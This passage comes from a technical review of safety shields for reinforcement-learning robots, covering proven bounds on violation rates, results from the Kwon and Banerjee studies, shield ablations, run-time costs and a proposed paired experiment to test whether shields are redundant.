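Suppose a robot has to stay 0.3 metres from an obstacle, and Γ is 0.1 metres. An action with a predicted distance of 0.6 metres scores 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so it counts as safe. An action with a predicted distance of 0.45 metres scores −0.05, so it does not count as safe.

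Unlike the perfect filter of Oh and colleagues, this shield can replace an action that was already safe. It also has no backup policy and usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so with a small margin it would detect a wall too late to stop a fast car. The method therefore suits slow robots that can turn away from a hazard quickly.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

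δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the share of prediction errors larger than Γ, and ε̄ is the share of steps on which no action looks safe. With δ = 2%, the bound is 2% if some action always looks safe, and 11.8% if none does on a tenth of the steps. The proof doesn't limit ε̄, which could be large if the robot often gets into states where every action is dangerous.

Even without a shield, RCPO, the constrained learning algorithm that the shielded method extends, had violation rates below 2% on five of the eight combinations of robot and task. The 2% figure is therefore less strict than it may seem, and the experiments have to show whether the shield improves on RCPO's rates.

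#### The results

The robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push an object or drive in circles without leaving a safe area. Training multiplied the physical parameters by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The main shifted tests used factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and three of the four tasks had two extra hazards. The comparison included six existing safe-learning algorithms, all of which received the true parameters as input.

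Kwon and colleagues report that combining safety training with the shield gave the best balance of return and safety, both in training and in the shifted tests. Each also helped on its own.

The detailed training results are less consistent. The table gives violation rates for the simpler of the two robots, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the range of rates when the shield compared 5, 10, 20 or 50 actions.

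| Task | RCPO | RCPO with safety training | RCPO with safety training and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2.50% | 2.37% | 1.96–2.34% |
| Button | 1.69% | 1.77% | 1.58–2.43% |
| Push | 0.63% | 0.82% | 0.51–0.90% |
| Circle | 2.47% | 1.55% | 1.38–2.16% |

Adding the shield to safety training lowered the violation rate in 9 of these 16 cases. When the same method extended PPO-Lag instead of RCPO, the shield lowered the rate in 13 of 32 cases. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't show that the shield made training less safe. They also give little evidence of a consistent benefit. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear pattern to random sampling and prediction errors, which can make the shield misjudge which actions are safe.

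The shield worked better with a more accurate model. When a Transformer replaced the function encoder, predictions became less accurate, returns fell and violations rose. However, the policy also used the encoder's output, so some of the difference may come from the policy.

In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues tested whether knowing the physics is enough by giving six algorithms the true parameters and comparing fixed physics with varying physics. When the physics varied, the algorithms' combined return for the simpler robot fell from 25.9 to 16.5, and their cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

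The six algorithms were model-free, so this does not show that an agent with an accurate model needs a shield. They received a friction value but no prediction of what would happen if the robot braked at that friction. A model-based learner could simulate the braking and practise in advance, but the study doesn't include one.

### A shield that keeps the task in mind

Adding a shield can also make a policy worse at its task, for example when a backup policy that only brakes keeps stopping a car in front of an obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by replacing the fixed backup policy with a planner.

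Their shield, DMPS, checks proposed actions in the same way as Bastani's look-ahead shield. When it rejects an action, it searches for a sequence of five actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵Q(s₅, a₅).

The rewards r₀ to r₄ come from an exact model, and the learned Q estimates the return after that. The backup policy must be able to bring the agent to safety from every state in the plan. The agent takes the first action of the best such plan, and uses the backup policy only if the planner finds none.

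During training, the policy receives a large penalty for each rejected action and also learns from the action the planner substitutes. It can therefore learn not to hit an obstacle and how to get around it.

#### How much a poor fallback costs

Banerjee and colleagues define recovery regret as the expected return lost because the shield's replacement isn't the best possible action. They prove that, given enough search and some conditions on the task, this regret shrinks at least in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the planning horizon. This decrease is exponential but can be slow. With γ = 0.99, γⁿ is still 0.95 at five steps and takes 69 steps to halve. In practice, the learned Q probably matters more than the short horizon.

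One experiment compared DMPS with Bastani's shield on tasks with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, rotating circular walls with small openings surrounded the goal. One robot could accelerate in any direction, and the other had two driven wheels.

| Task | Robot | Return: fixed backup | Return: planner | Interventions per episode: fixed backup | Interventions per episode: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
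| Moving obstacles | Any direction | −1.3 | 13.2 | 144.1 | 9.3 |
| One gate | Any direction | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Two gates | Any direction | 11.5 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.5 |
| Two thick gates | Any direction | −0.9 | 13.0 | 239.8 | 24.2 |
| Moving obstacles | Two wheels | 6.3 | 7.4 | 144.9 | 105.2 |
| One gate | Two wheels | 11.4 | 11.5 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Two gates | Two wheels | 10.9 | 13.1 | 52.5 | 5.5 |
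| Two thick gates | Two wheels | 8.5 | 13.0 | 106.2 | 18.4 |

Both shields guarantee safety, but they differ in what they let the agent do and learn. At the thick gates, the fixed backup policy kept pushing the robot back outside. In many of the tests, it intervened more often as training went on, because the learned policy headed more directly for the goal. With the planner, interventions became rarer.

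The comparison also included TD3, an algorithm trained with a penalty for unsafe steps and no shield. It had fewer than one violation per episode on seven of these eight tasks, but its return was negative on all of them. It had learned from the penalty to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. TD3 is model-free, so a policy trained with the exact model might have done better.

On five simpler tasks without moving objects, both shields, DMPS and the fixed backup, averaged zero interventions. They were redundant there, because an episode without interventions is the same as one without a shield. Yet on one of these tasks, the average return was 20.2 with DMPS and −1.8 with the fixed backup. A shield's effect on what the policy learns can therefore last after the shield stops intervening.

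### Removing the shield from an agent that learns a model

Few ablations from 2025 and 2026 appear to remove the shield from an agent that also learns a dynamics model. The closest is by Goodall and Belardinelli, who used the same Gaussian process model to train the policy and run the shield. After each update, they also tested the policy without the shield to track its progress.

On the cart and pole, the policy reached its best performance more than ten times faster than the model-free methods. But the final policy still needed the shield, which seems to contradict the argument that the shield is redundant.

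But training only weakly discouraged this policy from violations. Simulated trajectories ended at a violation, which is equivalent to a failure penalty of C = 0 in the lemma of Thomas and colleagues. If γ is 0.99 and failure follows within 20 steps of becoming unavoidable, the lemma guarantees safety with C = 0 only if every step earns at least about a fifth of the highest possible reward. The mountain-car task doesn't satisfy this condition, because its main reward comes only at the top. A larger penalty in the same model might have produced a safer policy.

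In one test by Jin and colleagues, new obstacles made the unshielded agent crash, but retraining it in the changed world removed the need for a shield. The retrained agent found the shortest path, which was slightly better than the path taken by the agent with the predictive shield. However, retraining took much more computation and required the agent to explore among the new obstacles first.

The agent with the predictive shield did better than the retrained agent when the change was temporary. In the test with the temporarily closed gate, the retrained agent took a 13-step detour. The shielded agent started on a similar path but turned back when the gate opened, and arrived four steps earlier.

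In two other ablations from 2026, removing a shield made results worse. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task using a record of earlier episodes, without changing their network's weights. In the SafeDarkRoom test, removing the shield raised the average cost from 0.92 to 2.00 and lowered the return from 0.90 to 0.81. Keeping the shield but removing dynamics learning raised the cost to 1.75.

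Both parts therefore helped, but the dynamics model only improved the internal representation during training, and the shield used learned cost estimates instead of simulating what would happen next. So the experiment doesn't show whether a shield is redundant when it relies on the same predictions as the policy.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a controller to choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the shield cut the average wait from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cart and pole, and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds on a quadrotor. A measure of how far the system strayed from its target roughly doubled on the cart and pole and tripled on the quadrotor.

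The paper concludes that a reward for stability can't replace the shield. However, the ablation removed both the shield and the penalty for triggering it. A policy trained with a similar penalty might have learned to stay stable without being overridden.

### What a shield costs at run time

Checking actions takes time, even if the shield rarely changes them. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, an episode of the Goal task with the car took 3.94 seconds with RCPO alone and 5.05 seconds with the full method. The 28% increase is about a millisecond for each of the episode's 1,000 steps. Across the eight combinations of robot and task, the increase ranged from 5% to 45%.

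The robot was close enough to a hazard to trigger the full check on 18% of steps in the car's Goal task, and on 7% to 29% of steps across all the tests. These figures don't show how often the shield changed the action. The full check doesn't fully explain the extra time, because the largest increase came on a task where the check ran on fewer than 8% of steps. Estimating the robot's physics probably accounts for some of the extra time.

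Looking further ahead is much slower. DMPS took an average of 0.4 seconds to plan each replacement, during which a car at 10 m/s would travel four metres. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised Python on a single processor core and expect faster code and more cores to help. They also train the policy to need fewer interventions, which saves planning time.

The Gaussian-process shield took 6.5 seconds to check 100 steps ahead on the cart and pole. When Goodall and Belardinelli simulated 5,000 random futures instead, the check took 116 seconds. Such a delay is itself a safety problem because the robot keeps moving while the shield calculates.

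### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a policy to avoid failure in a learned dynamics model and then tests that same policy with and without a shield based on the same model. The earlier tests of AMBS came close, since its policy and shield shared a world model. But the unshielded agent in those tests was trained separately, with a different safety penalty, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the shield's effect at run time.

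A cleaner experiment would freeze the model and policy after training. It would then run the policy with and without the shield from the same starting states, using the same random numbers. Each pair of runs would be identical until the shield first intervened, and would end in one of four ways:

| | Safe with the shield | Failure with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe without it** | Any intervention was unnecessary | The shield caused a failure |
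| **Failure without it** | The shield prevented a failure | The shield didn't help |

Suppose that in 10,000 pairs of runs, one with the shield and one without, the shield prevented 60 failures and caused 15, and both runs failed in another 40 pairs. The shield would have reduced the failure rate from 1% to 0.55%. Without pairing, an experiment would need about 4,700 runs with the shield and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

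The experiment should also vary the model's accuracy. With an exact model, any failures the shield prevents must come from mistakes in the policy. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, the policy and the shield may fail together because both rely on it. Adding a second shield with its own data or sensors would then show whether new information helps more than checking the same predictions again.

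To separate the shield's effects during training from its effects during deployment, researchers could train one policy with the shield and another without it, then test each policy with and without it. This matters because agents can come to depend on the shield, as the grid-world agents had before it was suddenly switched off.

The comparison should also be fair to the unshielded policy. A shield often reduces return while improving safety, and a larger failure penalty can do the same. Researchers should therefore compare the shielded policy with an unshielded one trained with a penalty large enough that the two have similar returns. They could also train the unshielded policy for longer, using the computing time that the shield would need.
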